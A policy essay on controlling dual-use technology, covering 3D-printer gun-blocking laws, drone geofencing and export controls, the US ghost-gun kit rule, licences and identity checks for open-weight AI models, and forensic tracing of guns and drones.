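Even a very accurate detector would mostly stop harmless jobs, because gun parts are a small share of what people print. Suppose users submit ten million print jobs, 100 of which are for gun parts. A detector that catches 99 per cent of gun parts stops 99 of those jobs. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else, it refuses about 10,000 harmless jobs, so only about one refusal in 102 is correct.

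These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published error rates for such a system working at scale. The result depends heavily on two of them, how common gun parts are and how often the detector flags a harmless object. The detector in each row below catches 99 per cent of gun parts:

| Gun parts in ten million jobs | Harmless jobs wrongly flagged | Gun jobs stopped | Harmless jobs stopped | Refusals that are correct |
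|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 99 | About 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | About 9,990 | 50% |

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on their consequences. Someone who prints 200 objects a year would get one about every five years, which is a nuisance. But false alarms wouldn't be spread evenly. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Lieb (2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*) that harmless pipes might look like gun parts and an S-shaped wall hook might resemble a machine-gun conversion device. A small firm that makes pipe fittings could have its print jobs refused every day.

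Neither state's definition of blocking technology includes reporting a user to the police. If they did, officers would have to look into about 10,000 innocent people to find 99 gun jobs in the case shown in the first row of the table.

The detector's two kinds of error also trade off against each other. To catch modified designs, the software has to accept looser matches, so it flags more pipes and hooks. California's June draft would have required the state to set acceptable rates for both errors, but barred it from requiring that the software catch every gun part. The final law leaves the matter to ASTM and the Department of Justice.

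### Why makers and security experts object

UNIDIR identifies four limitations of blocking software. It needs constant updates as new designs appear, people can get around it, it will flag harmless objects, and it depends on federal legislation to make all the relevant companies comply. UNIDIR leaves open whether AI could help with the first two problems.

Because there is no federal law, criminals can buy printers in another state, as the California Rifle & Pistol Association points out. A sales ban also won't affect the printers that consumers around the world already own. Lieb cites an industry estimate of more than three million, up from about 30,000 in 2012. The coalition opposing California's bill adds that people can build a printer from common components.

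In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) raises a more basic objection. He accepts the goal but thinks the method will fail for the same reason as digital rights management, the software locks that companies use to stop people copying films and music. A general-purpose computer runs whatever instructions its owner gives it, so it is very hard to make one that does everything except a few forbidden things. The owner also has the machine at home and unlimited time to look for a way around the lock. A person who downloads an AI model has the same advantage over its safeguards.

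Copy protection is a good comparison, but it doesn't prove that blocking would have no effect. Many people who could have copied films paid for them because copying was a nuisance. Schneier's argument shows that a determined owner will get past the block, but not how many owners are that determined.

Makers worry more about how the software would affect everyone else. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* relays a warning from Adafruit, an electronics company, about the effect on schools, libraries, hospitals and small businesses. Several aerospace and manufacturing firms opposed California's bill. The June draft exempted printers sold only to engineering companies, but that exemption is also missing from the final text.

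Others expect the list of forbidden objects to grow. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes fears that the same software could later block protest symbols, or spare parts whose makers hold the rights to the design. Neither state has announced plans to do this. But once every printer checks its jobs against a library, adding another kind of object takes very little work, and the debate over whether to build the system will already have been settled.

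Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports both states' measures, but he also said "it's not going to work" and called the legislation mainly a political statement.

### Whether stopping casual users is enough

Supporters reply that the software doesn't have to stop everyone. Barros Farrar says they are betting that most people who might print a gun would give up if their printer blocked it, just as people often drop a habit when the easy option disappears. Everytown, which sponsored California's bill, told the Judiciary Committee that the people caught printing guns are often teenagers too young to buy one. Everytown also says the technology already exists. An employee of Physna, an Ohio company that sells geometric search software, told Lieb that the method was mature and ready for this use, though Physna would presumably profit from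 a mandate.

Even if the bet is right, the benefit would arrive slowly. Suppose seven in ten people give up when their printer blocks a gun part, and people who want to print guns own the same mix of old and new printers as everybody else. The number of people printing guns would then fall by 14 per cent (0.7 × 0.2) once a fifth of the printers in use have blocking, and by 56 per cent once four fifths do. A 56 per cent fall would be a success for a gun policy, but it could take a decade to reach, and people who want to print guns have a reason to keep old printers.

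Some of the cases that supporters cite involve people whom blocking software probably wouldn't stop. In February 2026 police in Santa Rosa seized more than 165 guns and three printers from a 22-year-old, and investigators in San Jose found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in a teenager's bedroom. Someone with a business or a serious hobby has good reason to spend a weekend getting around the software. It is more likely to stop a 15-year-old who wants to see whether a downloaded file works.

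The coalition's best argument is that a casual user may not need any skill. One capable person can alter a design until it gets past the detector and then share it with everyone, so blocking hinders casual users only until the next altered file appears. Blocking will achieve little if altered files circulate for months before the library catches up, but if updates take days, a beginner will keep running into refusals and may well lose interest. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) presents the law as a way to prevent the next generation of ghost guns, which would require updates that fast. California's final text protects people who maintain an up-to-date library from being sued for sharing gun files, but it doesn't require anyone to maintain one.

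Neither state will have evidence on any of this before about 2029. Independent testers could produce some sooner, at little expense, if they were given a prototype, a set of gun files its developers haven't seen, and a much larger set of ordinary designs. New York's working group could arrange this test before it rules on feasibility. It would learn very little from a vendor's demonstration with familiar files, because known designs are the easiest to detect.

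### What DJI's flight limits show

Commercial drones have had a comparable control for years. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, built geofencing into its aircraft. The drone compares its satellite position with a list of restricted zones and will not take off inside one or fly into one from outside. Checking whether a drone is inside a boundary is much easier than recognising a gun part, because a tube may be a gun barrel or part of a lamp.

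In 2017, while Islamic State was using consumer drones in the battle for Mosul, DJI added restricted zones covering large parts of Iraq and Syria. It didn't need a law, a working group or a published standard to do this. The company still controlled the software on drones it had already sold, so it could add the zones through an update.

Nobody knows how many attacks the zones prevented. They didn't restrict home-built drones or other brands, and users could avoid the update or find modified software that removed the limits. Armed drone attacks by non-state groups fell sharply in 2018, but Islamic State's loss of Mosul and Raqqa is enough to explain the drop. The zones also restricted journalists and aid workers who flew the same models as fighters.

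In January 2025, DJI announced that it would stop blocking its drones in the United States from flying in most of the areas it had restricted. Pilots would instead see a warning, based on official aviation data, that they could dismiss. DJI was free to make this change because American regulators had never required geofencing. It had already made a similar change in much of Europe. DJI argued that responsibility belongs to the pilot, and that regulators now had other tools, such as rules requiring drones to broadcast their identity. The announcement came days after a civilian drone had damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles.

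A legal mandate would deny printer manufacturers that freedom, at least in the states that have one. Barros Farrar expects New York and California to be large enough markets that manufacturers may put blocking into every printer they sell, including those sold elsewhere, much as one decision by DJI changed drones in many countries. But a mandate takes longer to put in place. DJI could restrict drone use in a war zone during the fighting, whereas New York has allowed itself three years, and California can't start until a private standards body has finished its work.

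## Regulating sellers and checking end use

Sellers can consider the buyer as well as the product, while blocking software can check only the object somebody wants to print. An order for 200 drone motors is unremarkable from a flying school but worrying from a company registered last month in a border town. End-use controls work only if somebody notices the difference before the goods ship.

### How an end-use control works

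A fully controlled export goes through five steps:

1. The buyer signs an end-user undertaking, which names the final user, states the purpose and often promises not to resell the goods without permission. For weapons, the buyer's government usually issues or certifies the document.
2. The seller checks that the buyer exists, that its business fits the order and that neither the buyer nor its owners are under sanctions.
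3. The seller's government grants or refuses a licence. Under some rules it can refuse one even for goods that appear on no control list.
4. The importing country confirms that the goods have arrived.
5. Officials or the seller check later that the goods are still with the user named in the undertaking.

Small Arms Survey's handbook on arms controls covers certificates, proof of delivery and the authentication of both under separate headings. A genuine certificate shows who made a promise, and proof of delivery shows that the goods arrived. To find out where the goods are six months later, someone has to visit, or investigators have to recover an item and trace it.

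Most commercial goods are sold without most of these steps. A shop that sells a camera drone doesn't ask the customer for an undertaking, and nobody visits the customer afterwards.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) is the main international agreement on checking arms exports. Article 6 bans certain transfers, including any that would break a UN arms embargo and any where the government knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If no ban applies, Article 7 requires the exporting government to assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. The government must also consider ways to reduce these risks, and must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk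 remains.

The treaty doesn't define "overriding", so two governments can honestly disagree about the same sale. Embargoes leave less room for judgement. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, points out in guidance for officials that UN embargoes generally prohibit indirect as well as direct transfers. An official considering a sale to an embargoed country's neighbour therefore has to ask whether the goods will be passed on to the embargoed country.

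Article 11 requires exporting states to assess the risk of diversion, but only for complete weapons. The bans and the separate risk assessment also cover ammunition and parts. This gap is unfortunate because armed groups depend heavily on a steady supply of cartridges.

More basically, the treaty does not cover quadcopters made for photography, which fall outside its eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms. An exporter could send a thousand of these drones to a war zone without the treaty requiring any government to assess the risk.

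### Why control lists miss small drones

Export-control lists generally define dangerous goods by performance. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 supplier countries, uses range and payload. According to BIS, the American export-control agency, there is a strong presumption against exporting a drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Officials decide case by case on drones with that range but a smaller payload. The regime doesn't cover drones that fall below both limits.

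Governments drew up the regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and its limits suit that purpose. A camera drone that flies for 40 minutes at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 33 kilometres, a ninth of the range limit, but it can still drop an explosive on a trench or a school. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that existing export-control agreements cover only parts of the threat, and that no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones.

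The United States had already tried something close to lowering the limits, which seems an obvious remedy. Its national list used a flight-time threshold of 30 minutes, which according to the law firm Steptoe covered most commercially available drones. In August 2026 the government raised the threshold to three hours. Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026) reports that exporters can now send drones with shorter flight times to most destinations without a licence, unless the drones have a range of 300 kilometres or carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or gyroscopes.

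The change went against long-standing advice. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, called for stricter export rules on commercial drones when groups such as Islamic State were using them, while acknowledging that dual-use goods are difficult to control. But a list that includes most commercial drones creates a lot of paperwork for harmless sales, and an American rule restricts mainly American exporters, while Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones.

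The government kept some control by adding the newly freed drones to a list in its end-use rules, which require a licence for sales to military users in certain countries. American policy on these drones now depends less on what they can do and more on who is buying them.

### Catch-all rules and what the exporter knows

A catch-all rule extends licensing to unlisted goods. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, an exporter needs a licence to sell an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item is for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows this must tell the authorities, who then decide whether the sale needs a licence.

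Such a rule can cover a motor, a battery or a part nobody had invented when officials last revised the list. But it has no effect if the authorities haven't warned the exporter and the exporter doesn't know where the goods are going. An exporter that asks few questions is also less likely to learn something that could oblige it to give up a sale.

Boston Risk Group, a consultancy, argues that British controls let companies classify their own goods, and that companies have strong incentives to decide they need no licence. It describes three ways around the rules: using a misleading customs code, routing goods through intermediaries, and writing documents that stress harmless uses. Its three cases of British parts in drones from conflict zones show how evasion works but not how common it is.

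Intermediaries can get around even an outright ban on sales to a country. The EU has banned exports of sensitive technology to Russia since 2022, yet Brussels Signal (2026) describes an investigation that traced parts from large European manufacturers to Russia's Geran-2 attack drones, through traders in Hong Kong and mainland China. On paper, such a shipment is a sale to Hong Kong, so officials can stop it only if they find out about a later sale.

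### The anti-jamming modules in Myanmar

One diversion is documented well enough to show where the checks failed. In late 2024, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which examines weapons in war zones, inspected two navigation modules in Kayah State, eastern Myanmar, that people there had recovered from the army's downed drones. They also saw evidence of a third in a drone from Chin State, near the western border. Conflict Armament Research's *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* (2025) identifies the modules as high-precision satellite receivers that resist jamming and false signals. The army had put them in multi-rotor drones that it had altered to drop munitions.

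The modules came from a European manufacturer that the investigators didn't name. The EU first imposed an arms embargo on Myanmar in 1996 and has tightened its restrictions on the army since 2018. But DroneXL (2025), a drone news site relaying The Guardian's account, reports that the modules counted as neither military nor dual-use goods, so export controls didn't apply to them.

The manufacturer vetted a distributor in China and sent it the modules in March 2023. The distributor sold them, as part of a larger batch, to another company in China that builds drone components into finished systems. That company resold them to a firm in Ruili, a Chinese trading town on the Myanmar border. DroneXL dates the sale in Ruili to March 2024, while The Irrawaddy's *EU Drone Technology Found in Myanmar Military Drones* (2025) dates the distributor's sale to that month. On either account, the modules were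 in ordinary commerce for about a year before they reached the border.

The border company had signed a commitment that nobody would use the modules for military purposes. It diverted them within weeks of receiving them.

Conflict Armament Research found no evidence of wrongdoing by the distributor or the company that bought from it. The manufacturer's vetting may therefore have been quite accurate, but it covered the wrong company. A series of checks along a supply chain can give much less protection than their combined detection rates suggest. If three sellers each detect nine out of ten dishonest buyers, but the first two buyers are honest, only the last check can stop a diversion. One dishonest buyer in ten then gets through, rather than the one in a thousand implied by multiplying the three failure rates.

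In this case the last check was the buyer's signed undertaking. A dishonest buyer will sign one anyway, so an undertaking is useful mainly because it lets others act later, such as by suing the buyer, blacklisting it or comparing its conduct with its promise. If nobody follows up, an undertaking deters only companies that value their reputation.

The buyer's address in Ruili should have prompted closer checks. Anti-jamming receivers have civilian uses, including surveying, but Ruili is next to a war in which both sides fly drones and try to jam each other's. The seller could have asked who the final customer was and called them, or refused the order until it had an answer. The manufacturer could have required its distributor to pass the same conditions on to later buyers and to ask permission before anyone resold the modules near a conflict.

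An annual audit would have come months after the modules were gone, and even a visit after 60 days might have been too late. For small, portable goods, the money is better spent on checking the buyer before the sale. Later visits still help in deciding whether to supply the same company again.

Tougher enforcement at Europe's borders, which the campaign group Justice For Myanmar wants, would probably not have caught this shipment, because the modules were unlisted and the paperwork named China as the destination. A catch-all rule would have applied only if the manufacturer had known the army was involved or the authorities had warned it. Field investigations are therefore valuable to exporters. Robert Hunter Perkins, Conflict Armament Research's head of research, told The Guardian that the investigations aim to spot such warning signs, alert manufacturers and try to prevent the next diversion.

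Three modules can't show how often this happens, because investigators see only the drones that crash where they can reach them. Stopping this sale would not have grounded the army's drones, since the army could have tried another trader. China's restrictions on drone parts likewise slowed the resistance's purchases but didn't end them, an analyst told DW.

### The American rule on gun kits

Checking buyers is easier inside one country, where the same government can license the seller, inspect its records and prosecute it. The United States regulates gun dealers this way. A dealer must hold a federal licence, run a background check on each customer and record each sale. Licensed manufacturers and importers must put a serial number on each gun's frame or receiver.

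Parts kits avoided all of this. People are allowed to make guns for their own use without marking them. Sellers offered kits with a nearly finished frame or receiver, often with the tools to complete it. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had not counted some of these unfinished parts as firearms, so a person who would have failed a background check in a gun shop could order a kit by post.

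In April 2022, ATF changed its definitions so that a kit counts as a firearm if someone can "readily" turn it into a working gun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). A partly finished frame or receiver counts on the same basis. "Readily" means fairly efficiently, quickly and easily, judged by factors such as the time, skill, equipment and expense involved. ATF can also consider the tools and instructions that the seller supplies. The rule does not cover a raw block of metal.

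Companies that sell such kits must therefore be licensed, put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers. The rule also requires a dealer who acquires a homemade gun to mark it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. Dealers must keep their records indefinitely, whereas they could previously discard them after 20 years. Making an unmarked gun at home for personal use is still legal under federal law.

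Manufacturers and gunsmiths argued that ATF had read the Gun Control Act of 1968 too broadly. Lower courts agreed, but in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people name manufactured objects by their intended function, so the word "weapon" can include an unfinished one whose purpose is obvious. The Act itself lists starter pistols, which fire blanks, as weapons because someone can readily convert them to fire bullets, and some kits take no more work to finish than that conversion does.

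In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the Act mentions conversion when it defines a weapon but not when it refers to a frame or receiver. He argued that Congress would have used the same words for both if it had wanted to cover unfinished frames. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it would let a manufacturer avoid the serial-number requirement by leaving a small step to the customer, which the majority thought Congress could hardly have intended.

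The decision was narrow. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the government needed to show only that the law covered some kits. The Court left open whether particular products fall outside the law.

### Where the rule stands now

The Trump administration has defended the rule in court while considering whether to replace it. *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026), from the gun-rights news site AmmoLand, reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department asked for time to draft revisions, then signalled that it would keep the rule, and days later told the challengers that a new one was coming. ATF said in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on 7 May, that it was still conducting its legal review and would seek public comment on any proposed change.

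Then, on 17 August, Texas judge Reed O'Connor held that the rule violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms, an issue the Supreme Court hadn't addressed. But the government won three administrative law claims, according to The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, and Everytown expected an appeal.

O'Connor's order protects only Defense Distributed and current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation from ATF's enforcement of the disputed provisions, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). Because people can gain this protection by joining the foundation, the exemption could leave a large gap in the national rule.

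Others think the rule was too weak from the start. ATF treats a partly finished receiver for an AR-15-type rifle as a firearm only if the seller includes tools or jigs (guides that show where to cut or drill) that could make it work. A customer can buy the receiver from one shop and the jig from another. California and Giffords, a gun-control group, sued over this and won in 2024. On 21 August 2026, a federal appeals court threw the case out because neither plaintiff had shown that the rule harmed them, so it didn't need to decide whether ATF's interpretation was sensible (Stempel 2026, *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge*).

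The AR-15 exception makes the rule depend on what a seller includes in the package. An inspector can easily check the contents, but a seller can just as easily change them to avoid the rule. A rule that covered every partly finished receiver would close this loophole, but it would also apply to more people who lawfully finish one at home.

A later ruling could affect gun dealers generally. In *United States v. Deare* (19 November 2026), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales. It sent back the case of a man whom a jury had convicted of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence. The court didn't strike down licensing, but a trial judge must now reconsider whether licensing is constitutional. The kit rule works by bringing kit sellers into the licensing system, so it would achieve little if licensing were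 struck down.

### What the recovery figures show

American police recovered and submitted for tracing about 1,600 privately made firearms in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, a seventeenfold increase, or about 60 per cent a year on average. Growth slowed after 2021, for which the Supreme Court cited a figure of more than 19,000 in its VanDerStok decision. The number grew by about 86 per cent a year from 2017 to 2021 and by about 20 per cent a year from 2021 to 2023.

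The rule took effect in August 2022, so the timing of the slowdown fits. But fast growth from a low base often slows by itself, and 2023 was the only full year under the rule in these figures. Guns made from kits bought before the rule were also still turning up. A gun assembled in 2020 may not reach a crime scene until 2024, so recoveries would lag behind sales even if every seller had obeyed the rule immediately.

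Better reporting, by contrast, raises the number of homemade guns recorded. Police have learned to recognise these guns, and departments that once recorded them only as guns without serial numbers may now report them separately. The 2022 rule also introduced a standard definition of a privately made firearm, which probably made reporting more consistent. Better recognition probably explains some of the rise before 2022, and better reporting may have added to the rise afterwards, hiding a real decline in sales.

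In California, recoveries of unmarked guns have fallen by 37 per cent since 2021. This encouraging decline is harder to explain by changes in reporting, since police would have had to become worse at spotting the guns. But the state also tightened its law on unmarked parts in 2022, so we can't credit the whole decline to the federal rule.

Gun violence also fell over the same period, and police recover fewer guns of every kind when they have fewer shootings to investigate. The share of recovered guns that are homemade is therefore more informative than the number of homemade guns. If all gun recoveries in California had fallen by 20 per cent (an invented figure), a 37 per cent drop in recovered homemade guns would mean their share had fallen by only 21 per cent.

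No controlled study seems to have separated these causes yet. A study could compare states that restricted kits before August 2022 with similar states that didn't. The federal rule should have changed much less in states with earlier restrictions, so a larger fall in the homemade share in the other states would be evidence that the rule worked. Researchers would also need to count kit guns and printed guns separately. Recoveries of printed guns rose steeply over the same years, and if people switched from kits to printers, a fall in kit guns would overstate the benefit.

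The rules have probably reduced the supply of kits to people who can't pass a background check, because avoiding that check was a large part of a kit's appeal to them. Recovery figures alone can't show how large the reduction was, or how many of those people got another gun instead.

### Use licences for open-weight models

A use licence is the closest thing an open-weight model has to an end-user undertaking. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, comes with a policy that prohibits using them for military purposes or for help with weapons. Users accept the terms before downloading the files, but nobody checks whether they intend to comply.

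In 2024 researchers at institutions linked to China's army described a tool for military intelligence that they had built on a Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it couldn't take the model back. As with the modules in Myanmar, a promise about end use did not stop a user who was willing to break it. The breach came to light only because the researchers published their work.

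Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only of very large firms. This is understandable, because licences have more influence on companies that have lawyers, auditors and customers to lose, but a large cloud company is unlikely to carry out deliberate attacks. Many other open models come under standard software licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which don't restrict what the model is used for.

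### Identity checks by hosts and cloud companies

The hosting sites that distribute an open model's files and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run them could both check who is using the model. Hugging Face already lets developers require users to log in, share their contact details and sometimes wait for approval before downloading a model. This gives the developer a list of first recipients, but any of them can upload a copy elsewhere. The company in Ruili passed on the modules in a similar way, but it had only a few to sell, whereas a file can be copied without limit.

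Identity checks are more useful at cloud companies, because the provider continues to serve the customer after the check. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report when those customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider that later learned of an attack could tell investigators who had rented the machines and close the account.

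But a provider can know who a customer is without knowing what they are doing. Retraining a model to write malicious code looks much like retraining it to write ordinary code, unless the provider reads the data. Hospitals and banks rent private servers partly to prevent anyone from reading theirs. A sensible compromise would be to verify every customer who rents enough processors to run or retrain the largest models, and to investigate further only after a complaint or another specific warning. Small users would keep their privacy. Criminals could still use stolen identities or front companies. They could also turn to a provider in a country without the rule, so the check would work best if the main cloud-providing countries adopted it together.

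### Liability for commercial distributors

Legislators could also make companies pay for harm that they could have prevented. A business that offers an open model through its own website can keep the safeguards on, watch for abuse and ban customers. If it removes the safeguards and advertises the result, it should probably be held responsible even though somebody else trained the model.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, goes some way in this direction. It treats software as a product but exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into something it sells can still be liable for defects. The directive is better suited to cases where a product fails, such as a medical device that gives a dangerous reading, than to cases where a criminal misuses a model that works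 as intended.

American law has taken the opposite approach to guns. Since 2005, federal law has protected manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes others commit with their products, with exceptions such as when the seller knowingly broke gun sales laws. Supporters of that protection worried that lawsuits would ruin lawful businesses, and the same could happen to small AI hosts. Hugging Face couldn't test every model it carries for every kind of misuse. If it were liable for all that misuse, it would probably remove most of its models, including harmless ones.

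Responsibility for how a model is used should depend on control over that use. A company that runs a model for customers can supervise its use, so it should have a duty to do so. A site that only stores model files can reasonably have a narrower duty, such as removing a model once it learns that someone has altered the model and is promoting it for serious crimes.

### When the model runs on the user's own machine

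All three measures need a company between the model and the user. A person who runs a downloaded copy at home has removed that company:

| Measure | Model on a company's servers | Model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Use licence | The company can detect a breach and close the account | A breach stays hidden unless the user reveals it |
| Identity check | The company knows who is paying | A hosting site may know who downloaded the first copy |
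| Liability | Victims can sue a business with money | Victims have to find the user, who may have none |

When an attacker runs a model at home, there are no logs to inspect and no account to close. The attacker may still be detected when breaking into a network, moving stolen money or ordering DNA, but those are checks on the harmful act and would apply equally if the attacker had never used AI.

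The largest open models still need expensive servers, so for now identity checks at cloud companies can place some limit on who can use a new model. The checks lose this effect as smaller models match its capabilities.

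## Tracing misuse back to a person

A seller's records are also useful after a crime. If police recover a weapon and can work out who bought it, they have somebody to question, even if every check before the sale failed. But a printed gun has no sales record, a drone can often be traced only as far as the shop that sold it, and nobody records who runs a downloaded AI model.

### How police trace a factory-made gun

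Suppose police in one country seize a pistol made in another. A complete trace takes five steps:

1. An officer identifies the pistol by its maker, model, calibre, serial number and country of manufacture.
2. The police search their own records, in case somebody registered the gun there or reported it stolen.
3. If they find nothing, they send a request to the country that made the gun, or to the last country known to have imported it.
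4. Officials there ask the maker who bought the gun, then follow the sales through wholesaler and dealer to the first retail customer.
5. Detectives ask that customer what happened next, such as a private sale or a theft.

Tracing a gun through its records identifies the last recorded owner, who often isn't the person who fired it. According to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, American traces identified a buyer for 79.8 per cent of the guns recovered in 2023. But the buyer was also the person found with the gun in only about 13 per cent of the successful traces from 2022 and 2023. In 56 per cent, someone else had the gun, and in the rest police had no known possessor. If failed traces are included, about one gun in ten was traced to the person found with it.

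The buyer can still be a useful witness, or may have bought the gun for someone who couldn't pass a background check. ATF treats a gap of less than three years between sale and recovery as a possible sign of trafficking, and 49 per cent of the guns traced to a buyer in 2023 met that test. Dealers who close down must also send their sales records to ATF, which used them to complete 46 per cent of the trace requests it received in 2022 and 2023.

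### The International Tracing Instrument

The International Tracing Instrument, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 8 December 2005, covers tracing requests between countries. Small Arms Survey (2006) describes a late dispute over whether it should be a legal or a political commitment. Governments chose a political one, so no court can enforce it. They agreed to mark small arms with the maker, country and serial number, to keep records, and to answer each other's requests promptly. The instrument defines tracing as following an illicit weapon to the point where it became illicit, so even a perfect trace may end at a theft from an army depot, years before the weapon is used in a shooting.

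Many international tracing requests go wrong at the first step, identifying the weapon. Nicolin and colleagues report an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent misidentify it or identify it incompletely. The estimate is rough because it comes from an interview with one expert, but the causes are plausible. An officer may read the letter I as the number 1, copy down the wrong number or take a counterfeit for the original. Attaching good photographs of every marking lets a specialist correct such mistakes.

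Newer gun designs make tracing mistakes more likely. Plastic frames hold markings badly, so manufacturers put the serial number on a metal plate set into the plastic, or on a metal part visible through a small window. Criminals have removed some plates without ruining the gun. Modular rifles have interchangeable parts, so a single rifle may carry several serial numbers from different makers. IANSA's *Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls* notes that some forensic experts welcome this, because each number is another lead. But a number helps only if someone recorded it, and some national systems record only the main one.

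Other requests fail because the receiving government doesn't want to answer. A reply might reveal that its own army lost the gun or that an official broke an embargo, and the instrument lets states withhold information on grounds such as national security. Suppose 30 per cent of requests misidentify the gun, and half of all requests, accurate or not, get no answer. Of 100 requests, 35 would be accurate and answered. Perfect identification would raise that to 50, while getting every government to reply would raise it to 70. The non-reply rate is invented, but the example shows why better databases and training alone can't fix the system.

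### When there is no serial number

American police recovered 92,702 suspected privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023 (Lynch, 2025, *Number of ghost guns recovered at crime scenes has surged since 2017*). These made up about 3 per cent of the guns police submitted for tracing over those years, though the share had passed 5 per cent by 2023. Most crime guns in the United States can therefore still be traced in the ordinary way. Some home-made guns carry markings copied from a commercial model, which can lead investigators to the records of an unrelated gun.

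Cartridge cases offer one substitute for a serial number. A gun's firing pin and other metal parts leave tiny marks on each case, and examiners compare images of those marks to find shootings that involved the same weapon. The American database for these comparisons had 6.5 million entries by December 2023, according to the US Justice Department. A match connects two crimes but doesn't identify a suspect, so it is much more useful if police already have a suspect for one of them.

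A manufacturer can also engrave a microscopic code on the firing pin, which stamps it onto every cartridge case, but someone building an illegal gun at home has no reason to do this. Marking the ammunition is more promising, because home-made guns usually fire factory cartridges. IANSA describes a chemical tag, visible under ultraviolet light, whose maker says it can link each round to its last legal custodian. The tag would work better for army stocks, where a batch goes to one unit, than for shops, where hundreds of customers may buy from the same batch.

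### Forensic evidence from printed guns

Whoever assembles a printed gun handles parts that later users rarely touch. *DNA recovery from 3D printed firearms* (2026) tested whether those parts hold usable DNA evidence. The researchers had people assemble and handle Harlot pistols and FGC-9s in scenarios based on casework, then sampled internal and external surfaces. They recovered the assembler's DNA from inside the guns, with significantly more on the internal grip pieces than on the internal triggers. The assembler's share of the DNA was also higher on internal surfaces than on external ones.

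Examiners have to dismantle a gun to sample the inside, which may stop it from working, but a court may need proof that it fires. The study also found that up to 25 test shots transferred no detectable DNA from the shooter to the internal surfaces, so it is safer to fire the gun before taking it apart, at least for these two designs. Courts already accept DNA evidence, so the study mainly adds knowledge about where to swab. Investigators still need a suspect or a database entry to match the profile, and a defendant may have an innocent explanation for touching a part.

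Another method, micro-CT (high-resolution 3D X-ray imaging), has already been used in court. Goia, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *The use of micro-CT in the investigation of a case*, scanned two seized hybrid guns. The scans showed how the mechanisms worked, helped experts tell printed parts from parts made in other ways, and preserved a digital copy in case test-firing damaged the weapons. The judge and jury saw animations made from the scans. Such scans are good evidence of what an object is, which matters when the defence claims it is a toy, but they don't show who made it.

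To connect a gun to a particular printer, examiners can compare the gun's plastic with a spool from the suspect's home, or look for marks left by the nozzle and print bed. UNIDIR considers these methods useful to investigators and prosecutors but still limited. Matching plastic is weak evidence by itself because thousands of people may own spools from the same batch. Marks from the printer are more specific. In 2018 researchers at the University at Buffalo printed five keys on each of 14 printers, scanned the keys' surfaces and matched keys to printers with 99.8 per cent accuracy.

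Fourteen printers is a small pool. If a comparison wrongly matched one printer in 1,000, searching three million printers would produce about 3,000 false matches. Checking a gun against one printer police have already seized carries a far smaller risk of error. Toolmarks are therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a suspect. A careful maker can also replace the nozzle between jobs.

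A 3D printer could instead hide an identifying code in everything it makes, as many colour laser printers do with tiny yellow dots. The Secure Information Embedding and Extraction framework, which UNIDIR calls a promising development, aims to make the code survive tampering and breakage. Unlike blocking software, an embedded code doesn't require the printer to recognise a gun, so there are no false alarms. But the embedding system would have to be in the printer before the crime, which excludes the millions already sold, and it would make every harmless object traceable too.

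### Finding a drone's pilot

Many drones now have a radio equivalent of a car's number plate, called Remote ID. Under American rules, most drones that need registration must broadcast an identification number, their position, and the position of the controller or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, and police can match the number to a registered owner. DJI cited this system when it relaxed its flight restrictions.

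Remote ID works best against careless pilots, who have no reason to switch it off. An attacker can build a drone that never broadcasts, or fly where nobody is listening. A silent drone may still stand out at an airport where all lawful traffic identifies itself, but police then know only that someone is breaking the rules, not who.

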